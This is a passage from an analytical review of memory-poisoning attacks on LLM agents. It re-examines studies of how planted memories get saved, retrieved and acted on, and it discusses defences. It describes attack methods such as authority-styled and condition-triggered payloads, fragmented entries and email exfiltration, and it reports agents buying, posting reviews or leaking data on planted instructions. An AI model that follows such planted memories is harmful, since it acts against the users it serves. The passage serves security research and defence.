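Pulipaka and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of retrieval. They took 400 of their false memories, half with behaviour goals and half with agent-action goals, and put each one in a store with genuine memories. Half of the later requests were on the topic of the poisoned memory (goal-adjacent), and the rest were about something else (goal-distant).

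To isolate retrieval, the researchers asked each model directly to save the false memory instead of relying on the attack to write it. They used the model's own paraphrase as the entry or, if the model refused, a paraphrase from a more compliant one.

The tests used two ways of selecting entries. In the first, a separate language model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the request and the entire store, then picked the memories that seemed useful. In the second, the retriever used embeddings to rank a store of 40 to 60 memories and returned the top 5 or 15, with no minimum score. The table gives the range of retrieval rates across the six assistant models, each tested on 100 requests per row.

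| Poisoned memory and later request | Selected by a model | Embeddings, k = 5 | Embeddings, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goal, goal-adjacent | 90–95% | 90–92% | 97–99% |
| Behaviour goal, goal-distant | 3–8% | 3–6% | 34–44% |
| Agent-action goal, goal-adjacent | 94–98% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent-action goal, goal-distant | 13–18% | 98–99% | 99% |

With either method, the attacker can easily get the poisoned entry retrieved when the user raises the right topic. The methods differ when the user asks about something else.

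For behaviour goals, the measured rate at k = 15 is 34% to 44%, only slightly higher than chance. A retriever that picked 15 of 40 to 60 memories at random would include the poisoned one 25% to 38% of the time. At k = 5, the measured rate is lower than the 8% to 13% expected by chance. A false preference therefore doesn't match unrelated requests especially well. It is retrieved mostly because the retriever has to return 15 memories from a store of only 40 to 60. In a store of 3,000 entries, a random choice of 15 would include a given entry only 0.5% of the time.

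With k lowered from 15 memories to 5 in these tests, the retriever returned far fewer poisoned behaviour memories for goal-distant requests, while retrieval for goal-adjacent requests fell by only about seven percentage points. Retrieval of genuine memories would presumably fall similarly, so a developer would give up some personalisation.

The agent-action results look much worse, with the poisoned entry retrieved in at least 98% of goal-distant cases even at k = 5. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between requests to an agent and the planted instructions, which describe operational steps. The way they constructed the requests probably contributes too. They based the goal-distant conversations for behaviour goals on real chatbot queries on any subject, but for agent-action goals they shuffled tasks between test environments. A memory about hiring documents might therefore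 be tested against a task about server backups, which differs in subject but is also an instruction for working with files and tools.

Whether a planted entry is retrieved also depends on the entries it competes with. The researchers filled the store with general memories about users, taken from an earlier benchmark. If few of those concerned work procedures, a planted procedure could rank among the top five for almost any work task without being a good match. The same entry might rank much lower in the store of an agent that has served an office for a year, which would hold many genuine procedures. The 98% to 99% is best read as a result for agents whose stores hold little about the kind of work they do, including any newly installed agent.

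The selecting model was much stricter because it could return nothing, whereas top-k retrieval must return k entries. It still selected more agent-action memories than behaviour memories for goal-distant requests. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, agent-action memories resemble standing work preferences, which could plausibly apply to any task. An attacker could try to exploit this by wording a memory as a general rule. Because a selecting model reads the text of the entries, an attacker may also be able to persuade it, which is not possible with a cosine calculation.

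In a separate analysis, Pulipaka and colleagues followed memories that the attack had written on five of the six models and found a similar pattern. For behaviour goals, embedding retrieval returned 98% to 99% of these memories for goal-adjacent requests and 35% to 51% for goal-distant ones. With the selecting model, the figures were 88% to 97% and 5% to 7%. The memory writer's rephrasing therefore did not seem to make the entries harder to retrieve.

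### How often the user raises the topic

Nobody in these studies measured how often a real user asks about the subject of a planted memory. In the sleeper study, half of the requests were goal-adjacent by design, and the model that generated them had been told what the planted memory was. An automatic check removed conversations that gave the goal away, but the remaining ones still suited the memory better than a stranger's guess would. If w is the share of sessions on the right topic, the retrieval rate over all sessions is

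w · r_adjacent + (1 − w) · r_distant

If a selecting model retrieves a behaviour memory in 92% of on-topic sessions and 5% of off-topic ones, and one session in twenty is on topic, the overall retrieval rate is about 9%. Only about half of those retrievals would be in on-topic sessions.

A low rate per session is less reassuring when an entry stays in the store for months. Gowda points out that the attacker acts once, while every new request gives the entry another chance to be retrieved. If sessions are independent, the same figures give about a 61% chance of at least one on-topic retrieval over 20 sessions and 91% over 50. A false brand preference can still serve the attacker after that many sessions, but an attack tied to a particular purchase or deadline may not.

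### Retrieval on unrelated tasks

*Zombie Agents* seems to report a payload that the retriever returns even for unrelated tasks, which these results make unlikely. The method, which Yang and colleagues call semantic aliasing, wraps the malicious instruction in various carrier sentences, each close to some common subject, so that at least one copy should match almost any request. This is the same idea as planting several variants, and the limit on similarity still applies to each copy.

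The experimental setup strongly favored the attack. After the 300 baited tasks that led the agent to the malicious page, about 240 of the store's 3,000 entries were copies of the payload. The agent then did 20 rounds of ordinary web tasks, such as finding the latest price of a product. When the retriever returned 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

With 240 copies, 8% of the store is poisoned. Even a retriever that picked 50 entries at random would return about four copies on average, and would miss all of them less than 2% of the time. Near-certain retrieval under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of how well any single copy matches the request.

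Similarity did play a part, since 23 copies is nearly six times what chance would give. The carrier sentences may explain some of this, but the records may also have resembled one another because the baited tasks and the later ones were all web tasks for the same agent. Yang and colleagues did not test the carrier sentences separately, and the payload they print contains three general instructions for every task and no carrier sentences about particular subjects.

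On average, a given copy has about a 10% chance (23/240) of being among the 50 entries returned. If the agent reads a page once and stores one copy, the chance of retrieving it would be closer to 10% than to 100%. It would be even lower for a retriever that returns 5 or 10 entries, as many do.

The paper also describes two cases that start from a single exposure. In one, a medical agent reads a poisoned forum while researching a drug, and it retrieves the payload later, when a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's history. In the other, a shopping agent picks up a payload from a coupon site. Yang and colleagues give no retrieval rate, store size or value of k for either case. If the store was nearly empty, the retriever would have returned the payload for any request.

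The experiment shows that an attacker who can flood a store can reach unrelated tasks, but it doesn't show that one well-written entry can do so. A web-content attacker could come closest to flooding if an agent routinely revisited a page, for instance to check a price every morning, and saved a new record each time.

### Designs that load every memory

None of these limits apply when the program puts the whole store into the context in every session. The retrieval rate is then 100%, whatever the user asks and however many genuine entries cover the topic. Pulipaka and colleagues describe putting the whole store into the context as the most common approach, and give ChatGPT and OpenClaw as examples.

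This makes the attacker's work simpler. They no longer have to guess the user's requests, so they can word the payload entirely for the memory writer and the model that will read the entry. A general instruction that would match no particular request under similarity search becomes practical, because it will be in the model's context during every task. The model may still ignore an entry unrelated to the request, but that depends on how it uses its memories, not on how the program selects them.

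Developers can load everything only while the store is small. A thousand entries of 50 tokens each would add 50,000 tokens to every request, making the agent slower and more expensive to run. As the store grows, the program has to drop entries, summarise them or select which ones to load, and similarity may then matter again. Some agents already combine the two designs by loading some files in full and searching the rest.

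## From a retrieved memory to an action

Once the retriever has placed a poisoned entry in the context, the entry is text in front of a model that also has a user's request to fulfil. *MemVenom* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in web agents, writes the agent's action at step t as

a_t = π(g, o_t, r_t)

where g is the user's goal, o_t is what the agent currently sees, r_t is the set of recalled memories, and π is the model together with the software that turns its output into actions. The attacker has influenced r_t but usually has no influence over g or o_t in the later session.

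The agent carries out the attacker's intended act only if the model treats the entry as trustworthy and relevant to the goal. If the entry applies only under some condition, that condition must also hold. The agent also needs a tool that can perform the act and permission to use it.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example in which an attacker disguises a command as a maintenance rule. The command deletes the agent's working folder. The agent mistakes the rule for a user preference and saves it. In a later session, the retriever returns the entry and the agent passes the command to a tool that runs it. The same entry would have no effect in an assistant that can only search the web and draft emails.

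The agent's tools also limit what a false preference can do. Dash and colleagues give the example of a page that plants a preference for skipping two-factor authentication, which the agent then follows in every later session. This works only if the agent can choose whether to use two-factor authentication. If the service requires a code, the agent can't skip that step, whatever its memory contains.

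### False facts and stored instructions

A poisoned entry can state something false or give the agent an instruction. If the entry falsely says that the user likes a certain brand, training the model to refuse strangers' instructions doesn't help, because the entry contains no instruction. The model treats the claim as a real preference and recommends the brand when the user asks what to buy. The later session is unlikely to contradict the claim, because users rarely restate their tastes.

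An instruction to open a certain address is easier to recognise as an attack, because the user did not ask for that. But many entries fall between these two types. Pulipaka and colleagues worded many of their agent-action memories as standing work preferences, such as always sending finished files to a particular archive. One such memory raises a security team's alarm threshold for password guessing from 5 failed attempts to 50. An agent that follows such an entry can still appear to be doing what the user asked.

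The researchers call this contextual assimilation: the model absorbs a poisoned memory because it resembles useful background, such as a preference, a constraint or a workflow requirement. They measured it in new sessions without the hostile document. For behaviour goals, a simulated user talked with the assistant for three to six turns. For agent-action goals, the agent carried out a task with files in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw. A judge model then decided whether the memory had affected the result. The table gives the usage rates, each based on 100 sessions.

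| Model | Behaviour goals, goal-adjacent | Behaviour goals, goal-distant | Agent-action goals, goal-adjacent | Agent-action goals, goal-distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

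The model used the memory 42% to 89% of the time when the user's request was on the memory's topic and 0% to 17% of the time when it was not. The topic therefore matters even in designs that load every memory into every session, because the model usually ignores entries unrelated to the request. Agent-action memories affected unrelated tasks more often than false preferences did, probably because a rule about handling files can seem to apply to any work with files.

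A model that resists saving a memory may still act on it. With a memory tool, Claude saved only 6.5% of the agent-action memories, but it used them in 60% of on-topic sessions once they were in its store. One likely reason is that the text first reaches the model in a stranger's document but later appears among the assistant's own notes. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern for behaviour goals, saving nearly all of the false memories but using them in fewer than half of the on-topic conversations.

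Like the retrieval rates, these figures come from entries that the researchers planted and requests that matched the entries' topics. Some of the entries might never have reached a real memory store, since Claude refused to save 43.5% of the agent-action memories even when asked directly. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 97.5% of the agent-action cases. For behaviour goals, where influence is harder to define, the agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

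A false preference most easily influences an agent when the user's request leaves a choice open. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called MCFA in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrides the user's explicit instruction and determines which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. The survey also describes MemoryGraft, which plants records of supposed past successes. When the agent meets a similar task, it copies the recorded method without being instructed to.

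### Entries that wait for a condition

If the agent obeyed a planted instruction immediately, it might reveal the attack in the same session in which it read the page. An attacker can avoid this by making the instruction conditional. In the study behind the product-page attack, Zou and colleagues built every payload from a phrase marking the text as important, a condition, and an action. The condition is usually that the current page's address belongs to the target site and the agent is about to act there. While the agent is still shopping on the first site, the condition is false, so it finishes the task and the user notices nothing.

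The researchers state this as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the payload x to maximise

Pr[ g ∈ Traj(T_B, E_B, m_A) ]

the probability that the target act g occurs in the trajectory of a later task T_B, on a website E_B, with the poisoned memory m_A in the context. The constraint is that the earlier task must turn out just as it would have without x.

When the agents browsed freely, the condition almost always kept them from acting during the first task. Eight of the ten combinations of model and payload produced no premature acts, and the other two produced one and two in about 280 tasks. Some of these models hardly ever obeyed the payload, so their zeros are weak evidence that the condition worked. GPT-OSS-120B is better evidence, because it never acted during the first task but did in 13.5% of later tasks.

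Some conditions are easier for the model to check than others. The page address appears in every observation, so the model only has to compare two pieces of text. Deciding whether a task is going badly takes judgement, and models may judge the same situation differently. Other conditions refer to ordinary events, such as preparing a monthly financial report. In the attack by Dash and colleagues that depends on the user saying yes, by contrast, the condition controls whether the agent saves the entry, not whether it later acts on it.

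A condition also reduces the attacker's chances, because

Pr(act) = Pr(condition holds) · Pr(act | condition holds)

A narrow condition keeps the entry inconspicuous but leaves fewer sessions in which it can do anything.

### A test across two websites

Zou and colleagues published an attack called eTAMP (environment-injected trajectory-based agent memory poisoning) in April 2026. They tested it in WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks with working copies of a shop, a Reddit-style forum and a classified ads site. They used about 280 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair on different sites. In 84 pairs, the memory came from the forum and the later task was on the classifieds site. Another 93 went from the forum to the shop, and 103 to 106, depending on the model, went from the shop to the forum.

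The researchers compared three payloads. The plain payload combines known injection techniques, such as emphasis and an order to disregard earlier instructions. The authority payload is written to look like a system message about recovering from an error. The struggle payload resembles the plain one but applies only if the agent is having difficulty with its task. In all three, the attacker's goal is to make the agent issue a single command to open a web address that would buy a product or post a five-star review. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued that command at any step.

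They tested the struggle payload both under normal conditions and with errors that they induced in the agent's clicks, scrolling and typing.

| Model | Plain | Authority | Struggle, normal conditions | Struggle, induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
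| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The highest rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini and 23.4% for GPT-5.2. These rates cover only the use of a memory, not its writing or retrieval, because the main experiment used matched tasks and constructed records that already contained the payload. In a check with agents that browsed freely, the success rate among records that picked up the payload was close to the rate for constructed records (17.9% against 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B with the plain payload). The check did not include induced errors or GPT-5.2, so both of the highest rates rest entirely on constructed records.

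The most effective payload depended on the model. GPT-5.2 followed the authority payload twelve times as often as the plain one, while GPT-OSS-120B followed the plain one more often. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses could easily choose the less effective payload.

The direction between sites also mattered. With induced errors, GPT-5-mini issued the command in 53.4% of pairs that went from the shop to the forum but in only 13.1% of those that went from the forum to the classifieds site. Zou and colleagues suggest that agents are more willing to post a review than to buy something because less is at stake. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because with the authority payload it attempted the unwanted purchase in 42.9% of pairs on the classifieds site but posted the review in only 14.3% on the forum.

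A model might resist an attack because it overlooks one instruction in a long record. To check, the researchers asked five of the models to find the authority payload. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B found it every time but obeyed it in only 22.3% and 5.7% of the attack runs, respectively, so something other than oversight must explain why they usually did not act on it. GPT-OSS-120B found the payload in only 6.7% of cases, less often than it had obeyed it, so the test seems to understate what this model notices, perhaps because the model sometimes returned empty answers.

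Repeating the user's objective to the agent at every step did not help either. GPT-5.2's rate for the authority payload was 25.2%, slightly higher than before.

The agents also rarely completed their legitimate tasks. Their success rate never exceeded 17.6%, and GPT-5-mini's was 10.7% in the condition where it obeyed the attacker most often. The results may not apply to agents that people would trust with purchases. An agent that finishes quickly has fewer opportunities to follow a planted instruction, but it may also be better at carrying one out.

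### Whether errors make agents more obedient

To induce errors, Zou and colleagues made the software ignore 40% of clicks, reverse every scroll and substitute letters in all typed text. They also raised the step limit from 15 to 37 so that agents could still finish. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 3.6% to 32.5%. They conclude that struggling agents are much more likely to follow questionable instructions, which they call frustration exploitation.

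The experiment does not rule out two simpler explanations. Only the struggle payload was tested with induced errors, and its condition is false when everything works. The 3.6% may therefore partly reflect the model correctly waiting for a condition that was never met. The agents also took about twice as many steps, which gave them more chances to follow the payload.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra steps could explain. If an agent is equally likely to obey at each step, then increasing the average number of steps from n₁ to n₂ changes the success rate from p to

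1 − (1 − p)^(n₂/n₁)

| Model | Average steps, normal and with errors | Rate under normal conditions | Rate expected from extra steps alone | Measured rate with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 and 17.7 | 3.6% | 8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.7 and 17.5 | 6.4% | 12% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7 and 21.1 | 6.0% | 14% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7.9 and 15.1 | 2.1% | 4% | 12.0% |

The extra steps could explain the whole increase in GPT-OSS-120B, but only a small part of it in GPT-5-mini. The rest could arise because the condition is true more often, or because the agent is more likely to obey when it is. Running the plain payload with the same errors and step limit would help tell these explanations apart, because that payload doesn't depend on the agent struggling.

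For a defender, the cause matters less than the fact that a payload can stay inactive until a website malfunctions. But the attacker doesn't control the website used in the later task and can't make it malfunction. The 32.5% rate applies to an almost unusable site. Real sites drop clicks and load badly, but they rarely scramble all typed text.

### Permissions limited to the current site

A rule that confines an agent to the site of its current task may not stop a delayed action like the one in the product-page attack, because the user has already sent the agent to the target site when the action occurs. Zou and colleagues argue that the attack would get past such a rule. They did not test it against a permission system, but their argument seems sound because the rule checks only where the agent acts.

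Other rules check the agent's action or its reason for acting. The table applies four of them to two acts from the study. In one, the agent writes a fake review while researching games for the user. In the other, it adds an unwanted product while shopping for something else.

| What the rule checks | Fake review during research | Unwanted product during shopping |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Allows it | Allows it |
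| The kind of act, judged by the user's request | Blocks it, since research requires no posting | Allows it, since shopping includes buying |
| The exact act, which the user must confirm | Blocks it if the user reads the prompt | Blocks it if the user notices the product |
| Where the instruction came from | Blocks it if the store kept the label of the page | Blocks it if the store kept the label of the page |

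A rule based on the kind of act has to be strict about what counts as reading. In the experiment, the agent does harm by opening an address, so a rule that treats all page visits as harmless would allow it. Well-designed sites don't complete a purchase just because someone opens a link, but an agent's developer can't rely on every site being well designed. The system should also set permissions before it loads any memories. If a model decides what a task requires while the poisoned entry is in its context, the entry could lead it to widen the permissions that were supposed to limit the entry's effects.

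Confirmation covers both acts, but it depends on the user's attention. A user who approves dozens of routine steps a day may approve one more without reading it. Asking only about purchases, posts, deletions and messages to new recipients would make users more likely to read each request carefully.

Rules based on origin require the system to track where an instruction came from, even after it has passed through memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing the basis of an agent's actions, links the origin of memories to tool safety and to information-flow control, which restricts where data from a given source may go. Under such a rule, an agent could use a seller's page to compare prices in a later session, but an instruction from the page could not trigger a purchase. The memory writer would have to keep a label showing the text's origin when it rewrites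 the text, and Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to do this.

None of these permission rules deals well with a false preference that only changes what the assistant says. If an assistant recommends the attacker's brand and the user buys it, the agent has done nothing that the first three rules could block, and the user has willingly confirmed the purchase.

### Entries that are harmful only together

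A system that checks each entry separately can miss an attack spread across several of them. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark published in July, studies such entries. It is separate from the trigger-phrase attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. Gao, Xia and colleagues tested ten models on the benchmark's 1,227 cases, which are of three kinds.

| Kind of poisoned memory | Example | Share of answers matching the attacker's goal |
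|---|---|---|
| Direct: one openly harmful entry | A false statement that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address | 45.4% |
| Compositional: several entries that are harmless alone | One entry mentions two deployment environments, another says the new one is faster, and a third gives its address | 51.7% |
| Dormant: an entry tied to a later event | A rule to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address | 76.7% |

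In the compositional example, each of the three entries could be an ordinary note. An agent that later has to pick a fast environment may combine them and send the company's software to the attacker's server.

Direct entries, which state the attacker's claim openly, worked least often, possibly because they contradict genuine entries on the same subject, whereas a dormant rule covers a case that the genuine entries don't mention. Entries that arrived through tool results, the route closest to web content, corrupted more answers than entries from the user. The benchmark uses different cases for each route, so this doesn't prove that tool results influence models more.

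To check that compositional entries depend on one another, the researchers removed them and asked again. Let d measure the difference between two answers, r the answer with all retrieved entries, r₋ᵢ the answer without entry i, and r₋ᵢⱼ the answer without entries i and j. They define

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

If the attack needs both entries, removing either one restores the correct answer, and removing both has no further effect. If each of these three removals has a measured effect of 1, then Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two entries influence the answer independently, their effects add up and Ω = 0. The average Ω for compositional cases was 0.18, which suggests that the entries partly depended on one another. Removing the whole set of fragments restored the correct answer in 88.9% of the corrupted cases.

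A compositional attack is weakest at retrieval, because the retriever has to return all the necessary fragments at once. When the researchers added defences that screen entries before saving them, the fragments entered the store but did not all reach the context in 38.6% of compositional cases. When all the fragments appeared together, the attack took effect in 83.6% of cases. The retriever returned three entries, so an attack with three fragments would need to fill all three places.

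Another test supports this. When the researchers lowered the ranking of entries from tools and other agents, the attack success rate fell from 51.7% to 17.0% for compositional entries but only from 76.7% to 71.8% for dormant ones. A compositional attack can fail if it loses one fragment, while a dormant entry needs only one of the three places.

An attacker who controls web content also has to get every fragment saved. If each of three fragments independently had an 80% chance of being saved, all three would be saved in about 51% of attempts. If the fragments were all on one page, their chances would probably not be independent.

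The benchmark's rates do not include these difficulties. With no defence in place, the store accepted every poisoned entry, and the retriever ranked entries by shared words instead of embeddings. The models gave short text answers and called no tools, so a corrupted answer does not show that an agent would have carried out the corresponding action. Human reviewers rejected 1,007 of the 2,575 candidate cases and marked 726 for major revision, often because the fragments of a compositional case failed to produce the intended effect. The success rates therefore apply to carefully selected attacks rather than to any set of harmless-looking facts.

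### What the attacker cannot do in the later session

The attacker is absent when the agent acts, so can't respond to what happens. If a shop changes its checkout address or asks for a delivery date, the agent has only the stored text and its own judgement. This favours one-step actions, such as the single command in eTAMP. A longer action succeeds only if the model fills in the missing steps itself. If the agent has a browsing tool, it could fetch fresh instructions from a page the attacker still controls, as in the renewal attack on sliding-window memory.

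A malicious memory can lead the agent to misuse its tools but cannot give it new ones. Ordinary tools are often enough, though. An assistant that can read files and send emails can already leak a document. The attacker also has to write the payload without knowing which tools a particular user has connected, and an instruction to use a missing tool has no effect.

The attacker also learns little from failures. A seller who sees no favourable review can't tell whether the agent never read the page, saved nothing, retrieved something else, refused, or asked a user who said no. Successes are more informative, since the attacker could have each version of the payload promote a different product and see which ones receive reviews. But if one exposure in a hundred leads to a review, the attacker needs about 300 exposures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

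The user's side also has difficulty connecting the two sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out that the poisoning is over before the harmful act begins, so a check that examines one turn at a time cannot cover both. The agent's operator may at least have records of each session, and could trace the act back to the page if the memory store had recorded where the entry came from.

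## What success rates mean from end to end

An attack through web content does harm only if the agent reads the attacker's text, saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. The probability of all four is a product:

Pr(harm) = Pr(read) · Pr(written | read) · Pr(retrieved | written) · Pr(used | retrieved)

Every factor after the first is conditional, so it counts only the cases that passed all the earlier steps. If researchers measure the rates that way, the formula is exact, even when the steps influence one another. If the rates come from separate experiments, the product is only an estimate. For example, the memories a model saves may also be the ones it is most likely to act on, which would make the estimate too low.

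### Two calculations for GPT-5.5

In the sleeper study, Pulipaka and colleagues measured writing, retrieval and use separately. The two products below are calculated from their rates for GPT-5.5. In that setup, GPT-5.5 saved memories through a tool, and a second language model selected which ones to retrieve.

| Case | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Usage rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goal, related request | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | about 50% |
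| Agent-action goal, unrelated request | 91.5% | 13% | 13% | about 1.5% |

In the second case, the attack gets its memory saved more than 90% of the time but fails in over 98% of later sessions. The paper's main results give a retrieval rate of 13% for this case, but an appendix gives 19%, and the higher rate would make the product about 2.3%.

The product also depends on which component writes the memories. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a behaviour goal and a related request, the same calculation gives about 40% with the memory tool but 9% with an external manager, which saved far fewer of the planted memories.

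All these figures assume that the agent has read the text. If one user in a thousand has an agent that reads the attacker's page, a 50% success rate becomes 0.05% across all users. That may reassure an individual user, but an attacker who doesn't care which users fall victim could still expect 500 successes per million users.

### Results when the stages ran together

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a coupled analysis on five of their six models. They traced each memory from the attack that wrote it to the later session, and counted every failed write as a failure of the whole attack. They don't name the memory writer they used here, but the write rates are close to those for the memory tool. The table gives the range of end-to-end success rates across the models.

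| Goal and later request | Selected by a model | Embeddings (estimated) | Whole store in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, related | 41.0–73.9% | 42.4–74.8% | 41.0–80.0% |
| Behaviour, unrelated | 0–1.0% | 0–8.5% | 0–5.0% |
| Agent action, related | 3.0–66.0% | 3.0–69.9% | 3.0–68.0% |
| Agent action, unrelated | 0–5.0% | 10.0–27.5% | 0–11.0% |

With the selecting model, GPT-5.5's rates in the two cases above were 58% and 2%, compared with the calculated 50% and 1.5%. Each measured rate is based on 100 cases, so chance could explain the differences. But the steps seem to influence one another. GPT-5.5 acted on 61% of the behaviour memories that the selecting model had picked for a related request, and on 54% when the program loaded the whole store. The selecting model may have left out some memories that GPT-5.5 would have ignored anyway.

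Claude had the lowest agent-action rate, at 3.0%. The attack got only three of 100 memories saved, and Claude later acted on all three. Its low overall rate comes entirely from resisting the attack at the writing step, and three cases are too few to show how it handles such memories once they are saved.

For unrelated requests, the 5% upper limit on agent actions applies only when a model selects the memories. With embedding retrieval, the estimate reaches 27.5%, which is probably too high. Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure how often agents used memories retrieved by embeddings in this analysis, so they reused the rate from the selecting-model tests, saying that the two were nearly the same. The 27.5% estimate is for Gemini, whose reused rate of 41.7% comes from just 12 memories, all of which the selecting model had judged useful for the request. With the whole store in context, Gemini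 acted on only 10.6% of its 66 saved memories. Embedding retrieval returned all 66 whether or not they were useful, so the lower rate seems the better guide, and it would reduce the estimate to about 7%.

Another set of results counts a memory as saved if any of several attack texts planted it. By this measure, Claude's rate for related agent tasks rises from 3% to 8%. A real attacker would have to get the agent to read all of the texts to reach the 8% rate.

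### More than one chance

These rates describe a single later session, but a saved memory may be available in many. If p is the probability that the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it in one relevant session, the chance of at least one success in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Reading and writing happen only once, so their probabilities stay outside this expression:

Pr(harm within n sessions) = Pr(read) · Pr(written | read) · [1 − (1 − p)^n]

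In the second GPT-5.5 case, p is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%. Over 50 sessions, the chance of at least one success is about 57% if the memory was saved and 52% per exposure. So a rate of 1.5% per session can become a considerable risk over several months. However, the chance per exposure can't exceed the write rate, no matter how many sessions follow, and that rate was 3% for Claude and agent-action goals in the coupled analysis.

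Real sessions are not independent, because the entry, the model and the user's habits stay much the same. A model that ignored an entry once will probably ignore it again when a similar request comes up. If one planted entry in ten works 17% of the time and the other nine never work, the average is still 1.7% per session, but the chance of at least one success in 50 sessions is about 10%, compared with 57% if sessions were independent.

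Conditions also change between sessions. Genuine entries accumulate and compete with the planted one, and the provider may replace the model. A first success can make later ones less likely if the user notices it and deletes the entry. It can also make them more likely, because the agent may save a record of what it did and treat it as established practice.

### One email and a hundred sessions

Das and colleagues tested every stage after exposure in a single sequence. Their benchmark, *Trojan Hippo Bench*, uses an email assistant that can read, search, send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant reads. The payload has to enter memory and stay inactive through ordinary sessions. When the user later raises one of five sensitive topics (finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents), the payload has to make the assistant email the user's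 message to the attacker. A theft counts as successful only if all the personal details in that message reach the attacker.

An evolutionary search produced a separate email for each topic and memory design by testing variants on a training version of the assistant. A language model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 and commented on it, so the search could use feedback from partial failures. The researchers then tested the best email on four cases with wording and personal details that the search had not used. Each reported rate is an average over 60 runs, covering four cases for each of the five topics, with three repetitions.

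The table shows success rates with no defence, after 100 harmless sessions. The emails used on GPT-5 were developed against GPT-5-mini and left unchanged.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Vector store of transcript chunks | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
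| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control. Without a memory, Gemini sent the data only occasionally, presumably when it opened the malicious email again in the later session, so memory accounts for nearly all of the successes.

The success rate on Gemini did not decline steadily between the first and hundredth later sessions. This suggests that the sliding window still contained the payload after 100 sessions.

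The 15% attack success rate against GPT-5-mini with an explicit list is hard to interpret because the benchmark reports only whether the theft succeeded. When the theft failed, the model may have refused to save the payload, or it may have saved it and ignored it later.

An attack developed on one model may fail on another. With transcript chunks, emails developed on GPT-5-mini worked nearly as well on GPT-5, but with Mem0 their success rate fell from 85% to zero. Das and colleagues suggest that Mem0 and the explicit list require more precise wording. They expect a search run directly against GPT-5 would do better, but it would have cost too much.

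### The order of the sessions

Das and colleagues also repeated the 100-session test 20 times with the harmless sessions in random order. The standard deviation of the success rate was 43 percentage points for the vector store and 33 for the sliding window. With the sliding window, the success rate was 100% in 14 of the 20 repetitions and much lower in the others.

These spreads are very large. For rates between 0 and 1 with an average of m, the standard deviation can be at most about √(m(1 − m)), which never exceeds 0.5. A standard deviation of 0.43 means that many repetitions ended close to complete success or complete failure. It also means that the average was at most about 77%, while the limit for the sliding window is about 88%. These repetitions seem to have used Gemini, whose main results were 85% and 100%, so those results are probably somewhat higher than a typical session order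 would give.

It isn't obvious why order should matter for a vector store, since the similarity between a chunk and a request doesn't depend on when the program saved the chunk. Perhaps the memories retrieved in each session affect the assistant's replies, which then become new entries that compete with the payload. Whatever the cause, an attacker can't control what the user does in the meantime. A success rate of 85% could describe an attack that works on most users most of the time, or one that nearly always works on some users and rarely works on others.

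### From email to web pages

Das and colleagues argue that their attack applies to any agent with a lasting memory, a tool for reading untrusted content and a tool for sending data out. They name web-browsing agents as an example but tested only email.

The results for raw memory should carry over best to web pages, as long as the saved transcript includes the page's text. With Mem0 or an explicit list, the write rate would probably be lower for a web page than for a personal email.

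An attacker can also expose an agent to a payload much more easily by email, since the email assistant has a tool that reads every message in the inbox. In the later session, the email assistant always has a tool for sending messages, while a browsing agent might have to submit a form or open a URL that contains the data. If the browsing agent's developer has restricted those actions, the agent may have no way to send the data, even if the payload was saved.

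In every test, the benchmark also supplies the user's later request, in which the user reveals personal details on the topic the email was written for. This is plausible, since many people will ask an assistant about tax or health at some point. But the success rates apply only to sessions in which the user reveals such details, and they would be much lower across all sessions.

### One payload and many later tasks

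*MemoryDojo* shows more clearly where an attack fails. Yang and colleagues took office work, travel, banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark. They joined compatible tasks into runs of 3 to 60 sessions and, in most tests, appended one payload to one tool result in the first session. The attacker does nothing after that. The attacker's goals are simple, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

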